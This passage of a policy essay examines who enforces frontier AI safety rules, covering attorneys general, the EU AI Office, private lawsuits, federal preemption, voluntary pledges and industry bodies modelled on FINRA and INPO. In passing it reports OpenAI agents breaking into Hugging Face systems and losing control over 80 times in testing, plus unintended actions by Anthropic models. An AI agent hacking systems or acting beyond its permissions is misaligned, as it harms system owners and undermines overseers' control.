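Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, under a section of the state's business code cited by the law firm O'Melveny. New York and Illinois also rely on their attorneys general. None of the three laws creates a private right of action over a developer's safety duties, so individuals and groups can't use these laws to sue a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence.

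California's one exception is for whistleblowers, who can sue over retaliation. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees, so a researcher who lost a year's pay would have to recover it under another law.

In the EU, the European Commission has the exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk, but neither can make it open a case. The Act does not give individuals a right to sue a model developer over a breach, though approved consumer organisations may be able to bring collective claims under a separate EU directive.

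### Five kinds of enforcer

| Enforcer | Main powers | Staff and expertise | Political exposure | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Subpoenas; suits for penalties and court orders | Experienced litigators, few engineers | Usually elected | Other states can use their own laws |
| Specialist agency | Rules and inspections, sometimes licences | Can recruit engineers for the task | Depends on who appoints its head and sets its budget | Another office may lack the evidence to act |
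| EU AI Office | Demands for documents, model tests, fines, withdrawal of a model | Technical staff and a scientific panel | Part of the Commission, which also handles trade and industrial policy | No national authority can enforce these duties instead |
| Courts hearing private suits | Damages and injunctions | Generalist judges; each side hires experts | Low for most judges, but funders influence which cases they hear | Another eligible plaintiff can sue |
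| Federal body | Varies from voluntary testing to suits over deception | Testers and lawyers work in separate agencies | The president appoints its leaders | States can act unless Congress has displaced their laws |

An attorney general's office handles many kinds of cases, from consumer fraud to charities, so it is less likely than a specialist agency to adopt one industry's point of view, but also less likely to understand the technology. Hirst and Hossain reported that Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. For comparison, the state's complaint against OpenAI names eight lawyers besides Bonta.

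An office with so many responsibilities can also find that they conflict. Bonta's office had made a deal that let OpenAI complete its for-profit restructuring. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations urged him to revisit the deal, arguing in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) that it failed to protect the company's charitable mission. Six months later he sued OpenAI over its safety practices, so the deal evidently hadn't made the office unwilling to confront the company.

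Elections can make an attorney general more active or more cautious. Florida asked a court to restrict OpenAI five weeks before the state voted for its attorney general, and California sued 13 days after its own vote. Neither date proves a political motive, but an elected attorney general has reason to prefer cases that voters will notice, and they may not notice one about a false statement in a safety framework.

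New York is setting up an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, while the attorney general sues for penalties. The office's staff can build expertise, but they will have to persuade the attorney general to bring a case.

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the five, at least on paper. It has held them for only four months, which is too short to judge it by its fines, because the Commission must investigate and hear the developer's reply before it can impose one. Much of the earlier work, such as requesting documents, can happen in private.

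At the federal level, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only with the developer's agreement. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, but its priorities change with its leadership. In 2024 it ordered an AI writing company, Rytr, to stop selling a tool for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leaders, it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

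Citizens can rarely force any of these public bodies to bring a case. The US Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they can't review a federal agency's decision not to enforce. Inaction can also be hard to recognise. Fortune wrote that the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex might become the first test of SB 53, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the Attorney General's office was examining the complaint, had rejected it or had never read it.

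### When a regulator stops regulating

Evolutionary game theory offers a way to study why an enforcer might stop enforcing. It assumes that people and organisations gradually copy whatever earns more for others in their position. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes such a game between a user, a developer and a regulator, taken from an earlier mathematical model.

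In one version, the developer and the regulator each gain 4 when someone adopts the developer's product. The regulator might gain, for example, because taxes on AI sales fund it. Making the product safe costs the developer 0.5, and being caught with an unsafe one costs it 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it punishes someone. The government may also reward the regulator for catching an unsafe developer. The table sets this reward at 3 and assumes that people adopt the product whatever the regulator does. Each cell gives the developer's payoff and then the regulator's.

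| | Regulator enforces | Regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 4 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.5, 6 | 4, 4 |

If every developer is safe, the regulator finds nothing and saves 0.5 by stopping enforcement. Developers can then save 0.5 by becoming unsafe. Once they do, the regulator gains 2 by enforcing again, and developers return to safety. Neither side can gain by changing when the regulator enforces a third of the time and a fifth of developers are unsafe.

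Doubling the reward to 6 would reduce the unsafe share to one in eleven. No reward could reduce it to zero, because a regulator rewarded for catching unsafe developers has no reason to look for them once there are none. Without a reward, the regulator would never enforce and every developer would be unsafe. If enforcement cost 5 instead of 0.5, the reward would have to exceed 5.5 before the regulator would enforce, even if every developer were unsafe.

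Public scrutiny can give the regulator a reason to keep enforcing even when there is nobody to catch. Suppose people learn whether the regulator is doing its job, and refuse to use AI when it isn't. An idle regulator then receives nothing, while one that enforces against safe developers still keeps 3.5. But if enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 by continuing, so it will stop.

Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who also have to decide whether investigating is worth the cost. When they investigate regulators, the mathematics shows that honest reporting, public trust, safe development and enforcement can last together if three conditions hold:

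1. Enforcement costs the regulator less than it gains from people adopting AI.
2. The penalty costs a developer more than safety does.
3. Investigating costs a commentator less than guessing, once the damage to the commentator's reputation from wrong guesses is included.

For the third condition, suppose a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time and loses 1 in reputation for each mistake. An investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if being right brings any reputational reward. If it costs 5, the reward has to exceed 9. Secrecy therefore weakens enforcement indirectly, by making it more expensive to find out whether the regulator is working.

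The reward for catching unsafe developers doesn't appear in these conditions because everyone is already safe. It matters when the second condition fails, meaning the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety. Developers can then stay unsafe and keep paying the penalty, while the regulator keeps collecting its reward for catching them. If unsafe products are still useful enough for people to adopt, these sanctions can continue indefinitely without making anyone safer.

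The outcome is different when commentators investigate developers directly. Users avoid unsafe products, so developers make safe ones, and regulators stop enforcing because they have nothing left to do. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, study a version with no regulator. If every user follows reports that are correct with probability *q*, a safe product pays better when

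(2*q* − 1) × *b* > *c*

where *b* is what the developer earns from adoption and *c* is the cost of safety. If *b* is 4 and *c* is 0.5, the reports have to be right just over 56 per cent of the time. That sounds easy, but once all products are safe, users can save money by no longer paying for the reports. If enough of them do, developers can become unsafe again without losing many customers.

These results follow from invented payoffs. The most doubtful assumption is that people stop using AI when they learn that its regulator is idle. Many people use whatever system their employer has bought, and a catastrophe could hurt people who never used AI. An attorney general's budget also doesn't normally depend on AI sales, although voters may provide a similar incentive by punishing inaction. The models are most useful for showing that an enforcer needs a reason to keep working when it finds few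 breaches, and that journalists can supply that reason only if they can afford to investigate.

### The same games played by language models

Both groups of researchers also had language models play the games. These simulations are separate from the mathematics and are much weaker evidence about real regulators. Buscemi and colleagues had copies of GPT-4o play the user, developer and regulator, and used Mistral Large in other runs. Each copy was given the payoffs and chose between two options.

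The two models reacted to public scrutiny in opposite ways. In single-round games, GPT-4o mostly chose trust, safety and enforcement when users knew the regulator's reputation. Mistral Large mostly chose distrust, unsafe development and no enforcement, even when enforcement was cheap. Over ten rounds, cooperation by GPT-4o's developers and regulators declined, while Mistral Large's fell at first and then recovered.

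In Balabanova and colleagues' four-player game, the simulated regulators mostly failed to enforce even when commentators were investigating them, contrary to the mathematical prediction. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models may mix the payoffs with attitudes from their training data. If so, the models' choices may reflect what people write about regulators more than how regulators respond to incentives.

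### One privacy law under many enforcers

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest real test of how much the choice of enforcer matters. The same rules have applied across the EU since May 2018, but each country has its own regulator to enforce them. When a company operates in several countries, the regulator in the country where it has its main European base takes the lead. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the largest cases.

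The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision. Other authorities can object, and if the disagreement isn't resolved, a board of all the national authorities settles it by vote. This lets other countries correct a lenient draft, but only after the lead authority has produced one.

Critics accused Ireland of delay. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. That year the European Parliament called for legal action against Ireland over its enforcement. The Irish commission replied that large inquiries take time because they have to survive appeals. It later said that it had imposed about two-thirds of all data protection fines in Europe in 2022. The law firm DLA Piper counted roughly €5.9 billion in fines across Europe from May 2018 to January 2025, of which Ireland had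 imposed €3.5 billion.

Disputes between authorities are better evidence than those totals, because an authority that supervises the biggest companies will impose the biggest fines even if it is fairly lenient. In a dispute, both sides apply the same law to the same facts. In December 2020 Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. After other authorities objected, the board told Ireland to reconsider, and the final fine, in 2021, was €225 million. In 2023 Ireland found that Meta had unlawfully sent Europeans' data to the United States but proposed no fine. The board required one, and Ireland imposed €1.2 billion, about a third of its €3.5 billion total.

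This shows that two enforcers can read the same law and evidence and reach very different penalties. Ireland was not necessarily captured. It may honestly have judged that a fine would be disproportionate, or have worried more about losing on appeal.

The rule also affects who can act quickly. In March 2023 Italy's authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, which made ChatGPT unavailable there. OpenAI had no European base at the time, so no other authority had the lead. OpenAI set up a base in Dublin the following year, and Ireland's authority became its lead authority.

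The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving enforcement to the Commission, so a developer can't choose a lenient country by moving its headquarters. But if the Commission's AI Office is too lenient, no board of other enforcers can overrule it, as one did to raise WhatsApp's fine.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

In the United States, attorneys general have so far relied mainly on older laws. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, at least eight states were already suing the company over alleged harm from its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California sued under its unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which lets officials act against dangers to a whole community.

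The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, and a prosecutor might understandably prefer the older laws. Under SB 53, Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI had broken one of a few specific duties, and could then win only a capped penalty. Under the older laws, he is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from them and pay penalties. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before, notably against former makers of lead paint.

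The case also shows how much an enforcer depends on the company for evidence. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state can ask a court to compel more, but that takes time.

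OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the break-in, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. Its first point is partly right, since Anthropic has reported unintended actions by its own models. But a state with limited staff has to start with one developer, and a ruling against that one would warn the others.

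Florida has asked for more drastic action. Its suit of June 2026 has ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary injunction in the same case to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His office had also widened an earlier investigation to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

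Such an order would be a much stronger sanction than any in the state AI laws, and it would let one state circuit court in Florida shape the development of a product used around the world. In the original complaint, the Florida Attorney General asked for an end to OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida". An order limited to the state might do little about a model that OpenAI trains elsewhere, while a wider order would invite the objection that Florida was regulating other states.

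### What private suits add

Private plaintiffs can act when public enforcers won't, and two groups of them sued before California did. On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and asked the court to prevent further hacking by the company's agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

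LASST alleges a breach of California's computer crime law. It also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). That law doesn't give everyone a right to sue. The computer crime law allows civil suits by the owner of the computer or data, in this case mainly Hugging Face, so LASST will need another legal basis for bringing the claim itself.

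On 12 November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent continuing harm. The plaintiffs want court orders rather than money. The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves. The state's Supreme Court has allowed an organisation to meet this test by showing that it spent resources responding to the conduct, but the companies will probably dispute whether these groups did.

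Much of the complaint's evidence is the companies' own warnings. It cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly, and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Such statements are fair evidence of what a company knew. But if frank warnings become the basis for lawsuits, company lawyers will advise executives to give fewer.

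OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. Class actions exist because many harms are too small for each victim to pursue. If 90 people each lose $1 and a lawsuit costs $5, nobody will sue alone, but together they can spend $5 to recover $90. Lawyers who receive a share of the award have a reason to organise the case, but they may also have a reason to accept an early settlement that pays them well and changes little about the company's behaviour.

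The strongest argument for private suits is that a passive or politically constrained official can't block them. Several plaintiffs can also try different legal theories, and a court can order a company to hand over documents it refused to give a journalist. But private suits produce uneven results. Three overlapping cases against OpenAI in the same San Francisco court could lead to conflicting orders unless judges coordinate them. Careful developers would also have to pay to defend themselves against weak claims, which is hardest for the smallest companies.

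Private suits are least reliable for the harms that frontier safety laws are meant to prevent. Plaintiffs usually have to show an injury, so they generally can't sue a developer that skips a test but happens to injure no one. A private right of action over the testing duty itself would fill this gap by letting plaintiffs sue over the skipped test.

California already limits private groups' right to sue under Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. A group must give public prosecutors 60 days' notice and can sue only if they don't take up the case. Critics complain that the law has made a business of small settlements over missing labels, partly because private enforcers keep a quarter of the penalties. An AI law could avoid much of this by letting private groups win only court orders and reasonable legal fees, and by limiting suits to serious breaches such as failing to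 carry out a promised test.

### Whether Congress will displace the states

Federal preemption of state AI laws could remove most of these enforcers at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a revised version of the ban from the bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for proposals for a national standard that would override those laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Congress has not overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

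There is a reasonable case for a single national standard. Frontier models cross state borders, and a developer may spend money on reconciling several sets of rules instead of on safety. The effect on enforcement depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress copied SB 53's duties but left enforcement to an agency that could not sue, developers would have the same duties on paper but no chance of a penalty for breaching them. The effect also depends on which state laws Congress preempts. A federal law that displaced only rules written specifically for AI might allow California's case against OpenAI to continue, because the case rests on unfair competition and nuisance laws that apply to every business.

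Companies can seek a similar result within a state law. While California's legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European Commission, which has no duty to protect Californians, would have been the main enforcer for developers that signed the code, and those that chose a voluntary federal agreement might have had no enforcer. The proposal would have reduced duplicated paperwork, but California could have done that by accepting the same documents while keeping its power to sue.

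Congress could likewise set one national standard and let more than one body enforce it. The federal law on children's online privacy, for example, lets both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general sue companies that break it.

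## Self-regulation by pledge and by industry body

Companies can also police themselves by pledge or through an industry body. A company that makes a pledge judges for itself whether it has kept it. Companies jointly fund an industry body, also called a self-regulatory organisation, to write rules for its members, inspect them and discipline those that break the rules. In the earlier example of two rival developers, each was 40 better off if it skipped its safety tests. A pledge to test reduces that gain only through the risk of embarrassment. An industry body could remove the gain by fining or expelling a developer that skips the tests.

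### How companies followed up the 2023 pledges

In 2023, AI companies began signing a set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, such as whether a company lets only relevant staff access its model weights. A company earned a point for an indicator only if the researchers found something it had published by the end of 2024 that showed it had met the indicator.

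The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13 per cent), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did something and didn't publish it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to tell the public anything, and a company with good security has a reason not to describe it. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The 17 per cent is therefore good evidence that the public can't verify this promise, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it. High scores also need caution, because they rest entirely on what companies chose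 to publish about themselves.

The study also can't show what companies would have done without the pledge. Suppose a company met 14 of the 30 indicators before it signed and 16 afterwards. It would score 53 per cent, but the pledge would probably explain no more than two of the 16 indicators it met. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, which might mean that membership encourages good practice, or just that large developers publish more. Researchers could learn more by scoring companies before and after they signed and comparing them with similar companies that hadn't signed yet. Wang and colleagues want future pledges to make such checks easier, for instance by having companies report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment.

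### The White House agreement of September 2026

The agreement of 29 September 2026 calls for more specific steps. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) uses "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Reports disagree on whether xAI or SpaceX signed. Rugaber and colleagues explained that Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

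The text is two pages long, including a page for signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should implement four layers of controls and audits. It gives no dates, but the companies and the White House task force agreed on some in early December, which Stan listed. The table combines the four layers with those dates.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
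| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
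| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and receive their reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The agreement lets each company decide its own controls and how much risk they may allow. It names no penalty or enforcer, and nothing in it can compel a company that changes its mind, though some reports described it as a set of mandates. The signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, and that it might make sense to put the steps into law over time. LaCasse noted in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

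Public embarrassment may be enough to make companies take the steps that outsiders can see. Journalists will notice if five companies have hired an auditor by January and the sixth has not, but they won't notice if an auditor does superficial work. The companies also haven't agreed on a date by which auditors must finish. Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue a company that falsely told its customers it had an auditor, but could hardly sue one for hiring a lenient auditor.

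Supporters see the agreement as progress that didn't have to wait for Congress. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged it "in many ways a positive step" but listed questions it leaves open. Duball reported President Trump's argument that models are so complex that it is hard for an outsider to "get into" them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the agreement "a start". The agreement asks for external audits a year before Illinois will require them, and it covers Nvidia, a chipmaker less well known for developing models.

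Critics object that the companies remain in charge. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard wanted legal liability and regulation instead. Even Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, also seems to have written the agreement. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relayed reports that he then drafted it. That is deliberate action by the industry, one of the three things that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. The test also requires a shift away from the public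 interest, which depends on what the White House would otherwise have done. The public lost nothing by Zuckerberg's drafting if the alternative was no agreement, but it may have lost a good deal if the alternative was a body with federal supervision.

Two more pledges followed. Ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but setting no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In December several developers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to "human-centred" AI that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse called the principles' binding force unclear.

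### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body closer to a regulator. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the work needs expensive computing and talented engineers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

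The companies at first wanted federal oversight of the new body, but went ahead without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. In late September they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as is publicly known, it was still a plan in early December.

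Other developers oppose the standards body. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but disputes "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Zuckerberg advised Trump against the body. He may have had good reasons, but the outcome suited developers that preferred to avoid outside discipline, since the agreement he is said to have drafted has no body that can punish anyone. Bill Gates objected for a different reason, saying that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

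### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, but American law makes it much stronger than an ordinary trade association, partly by requiring nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. A brokerage that FINRA expels therefore has to leave the business. FINRA can also fine members, bar individuals and inspect records.

The other is supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can amend them. It inspects FINRA, hears appeals from the people it disciplines, and can remove its officers. This keeps FINRA from being too soft on its members and from using its rules to shut out competitors. The Constitution may also require this supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision,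 because a private body probably can't hold such power without a government check.

An example shows what happens without compulsory membership. A company will pay a fine only if remaining a member is worth more to it than the fine, since it could otherwise resign. A fine therefore counts only up to *M*, the value of membership, and the earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* ≥ *G*, becomes

*p* × (the smaller of *F* and *M*) ≥ *G*

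If membership is worth 30, perhaps because it reassures customers, no fine can deter a developer that gains 40 by skipping its tests, even if the body is certain to catch it. But if the law shuts down any developer that isn't a member, and the business is worth 1,000, a 4 per cent chance of expulsion is enough to deter it.

Without a supervisor, an industry body's members also decide how strict it will be. If they choose lenient rules or stop enforcing strict ones, nobody can overrule them. A small developer that thinks the rules are unfair would have to sue, mainly under antitrust law.

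Even with both features, FINRA does not guarantee good behaviour. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. We don't know how many advisers would have had such records without FINRA. But this count was possible only because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, and no AI body yet plans to do the same for developers.

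### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is an example of an industry body setting rules without punishing anyone for breaking them. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on pollution, accidents and safety. Members assessed their own progress. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

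Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used federal records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants, which belonged to roughly 1,500 member and non-member companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business. They then tracked this measure over time.

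Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, which is easy when nobody checks. They could compare members with companies that never made the promise, which the study of the White House pledges couldn't do. But this comparison wasn't an experiment. Members were generally larger and better known, and they may have differed from other companies in ways that the data don't capture.

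Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies in 2013 that covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. In one, membership raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In the other, membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. If both results are right, the programme made accidents less likely with almost no sanctions, but failed to reduce pollution.

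A possible explanation is that the public blames the whole industry for an explosion but seldom notices a gradual release of chemicals. Chemical companies would then have a shared interest in preventing one another's accidents, but much less in reducing one another's emissions. This is a guess made after seeing the results, but it would be encouraging for AI if true, since an AI catastrophe would be as visible as an explosion.

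### The nuclear operators' institute

The most successful example of self-regulation may be the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, watches the staff at work for about two weeks and gives the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the heads of the other companies learn them, which puts pressure on the head of a badly run plant.

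According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close the whole industry. They also had a financial stake in one another's safety. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the operator's insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $100 million per reactor. The companies' joint insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so membership is compulsory in practice though not in law.

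In the earlier example, each developer is 10 worse off if both test than if both skip testing, so a body they controlled would vote against testing unless they cared enough about outsiders. Suppose that an untested model from one developer would also cause the other an expected loss of 15, for instance because an accident would lead the government to restrict them both. Each would then be 5 better off if both tested, because avoiding that loss would outweigh the 10 lost by testing. This shared stake would give them a reason to create a strict body and vote for a testing rule. The rule would still need a sanction, because each could gain 40 by breaking it while the other complied.

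INPO also had a powerful regulator behind it. For years it had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. The company listened only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, used its power to close the plant in 1987, having learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote to the company's directors in much harsher terms, and the company's leaders soon left.

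Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the 1990s, according to industry figures. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, as does the NRC, which tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every American operator belonged to INPO, so there was no domestic comparison group for measuring its effect. But in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC had detected the damage in time.

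### Self-regulation under a government threat

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty explain why a regulator in the background matters so much. In their mathematical model, customers hire agents, such as brokers, who could cheat them. An industry body decides how often to investigate the agents and how to punish them, aiming to make its members as well off as possible. The agents then compete for customers.

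In the model, competition between agents doesn't protect customers. If investigations are rare, customers have to leave an agent more of the profit to make honesty worthwhile. A rival can't win them over by asking for less, because an agent who earns less has more reason to cheat. All the agents therefore gain when the industry body investigates less often than customers would like. When the government can also investigate, the body investigates more often, but only just enough to give the government no reason to step in.

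In a simplified example with invented figures, the first audit of a developer each year prevents harm worth 95, the second prevents 85, and each later audit prevents 10 less than the one before. An audit costs 20 if the industry body does it and 50 if the government does, because the government has fewer engineers. The developers pay in both cases and would rather have no audits.

The government would carry out five audits itself, because the fifth would prevent harm of 55, while a sixth would prevent only 45, too little to justify it. The industry body keeps the government from stepping in by carrying out the same five audits more cheaply, and it carries out no more than those five.

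| Arrangement | Audits | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, no government threat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Government audits | 5 | 375 | 250 | 125 |
| Industry body, government threat | 5 | 375 | 100 | 275 |
| Best for society | 8 | 480 | 160 | 320 |

Self-regulation under a threat does better here than direct government enforcement, which is the best argument for it. But this result depends on the government being able to act. If the government had so few experts that an audit cost it 90, it would do only one, so the industry body would also stop at one, and the net benefit would fall from 275 to 75. Paying for public engineers can therefore improve safety even if they never audit anyone, because their existence raises the standard the industry has to meet.

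DeMarzo and colleagues studied fraud against customers, who have a reason to care whether their broker is honest. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, so an industry body for AI would probably be even more lenient if left alone.

The threat also has to be believable. American accounting firms reviewed one another's work for decades, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review just after Enron, whose accounts Andersen had audited, collapsed. Congress replaced this system of peer review with a public oversight board in 2002. The firms had evidently not feared losing the old system enough to be strict with each other.

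### Whether AI meets the conditions

These cases and the model suggest that self-regulation works when companies suffer from one another's failures, the industry body can see what its members do and impose a sanction they can't escape by leaving, and a public authority is ready to take over. The table compares the planned Standards Authority with the three older bodies.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
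|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Yes | Not in practice | No | Apparently yes |
| How the body checks members | Members assess themselves | Teams visit each plant | Inspectors examine records | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion, unused | Bad grade, higher insurance premiums | Expulsion from the business | Not announced |
| Public authority behind it | None for the codes | NRC | SEC | None |

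AI developers share some of the consequences of one another's failures. The break-in at Hugging Face increased fear of the whole industry, and a lawsuit in November named five companies. But most of the legal action over the break-in has been against OpenAI, and a developer may gain customers when a rival has an accident. Nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to gain from another operator's troubles. AI developers could strengthen their common stake by setting up a joint insurance pool, to which each would have to contribute if another caused a disaster.

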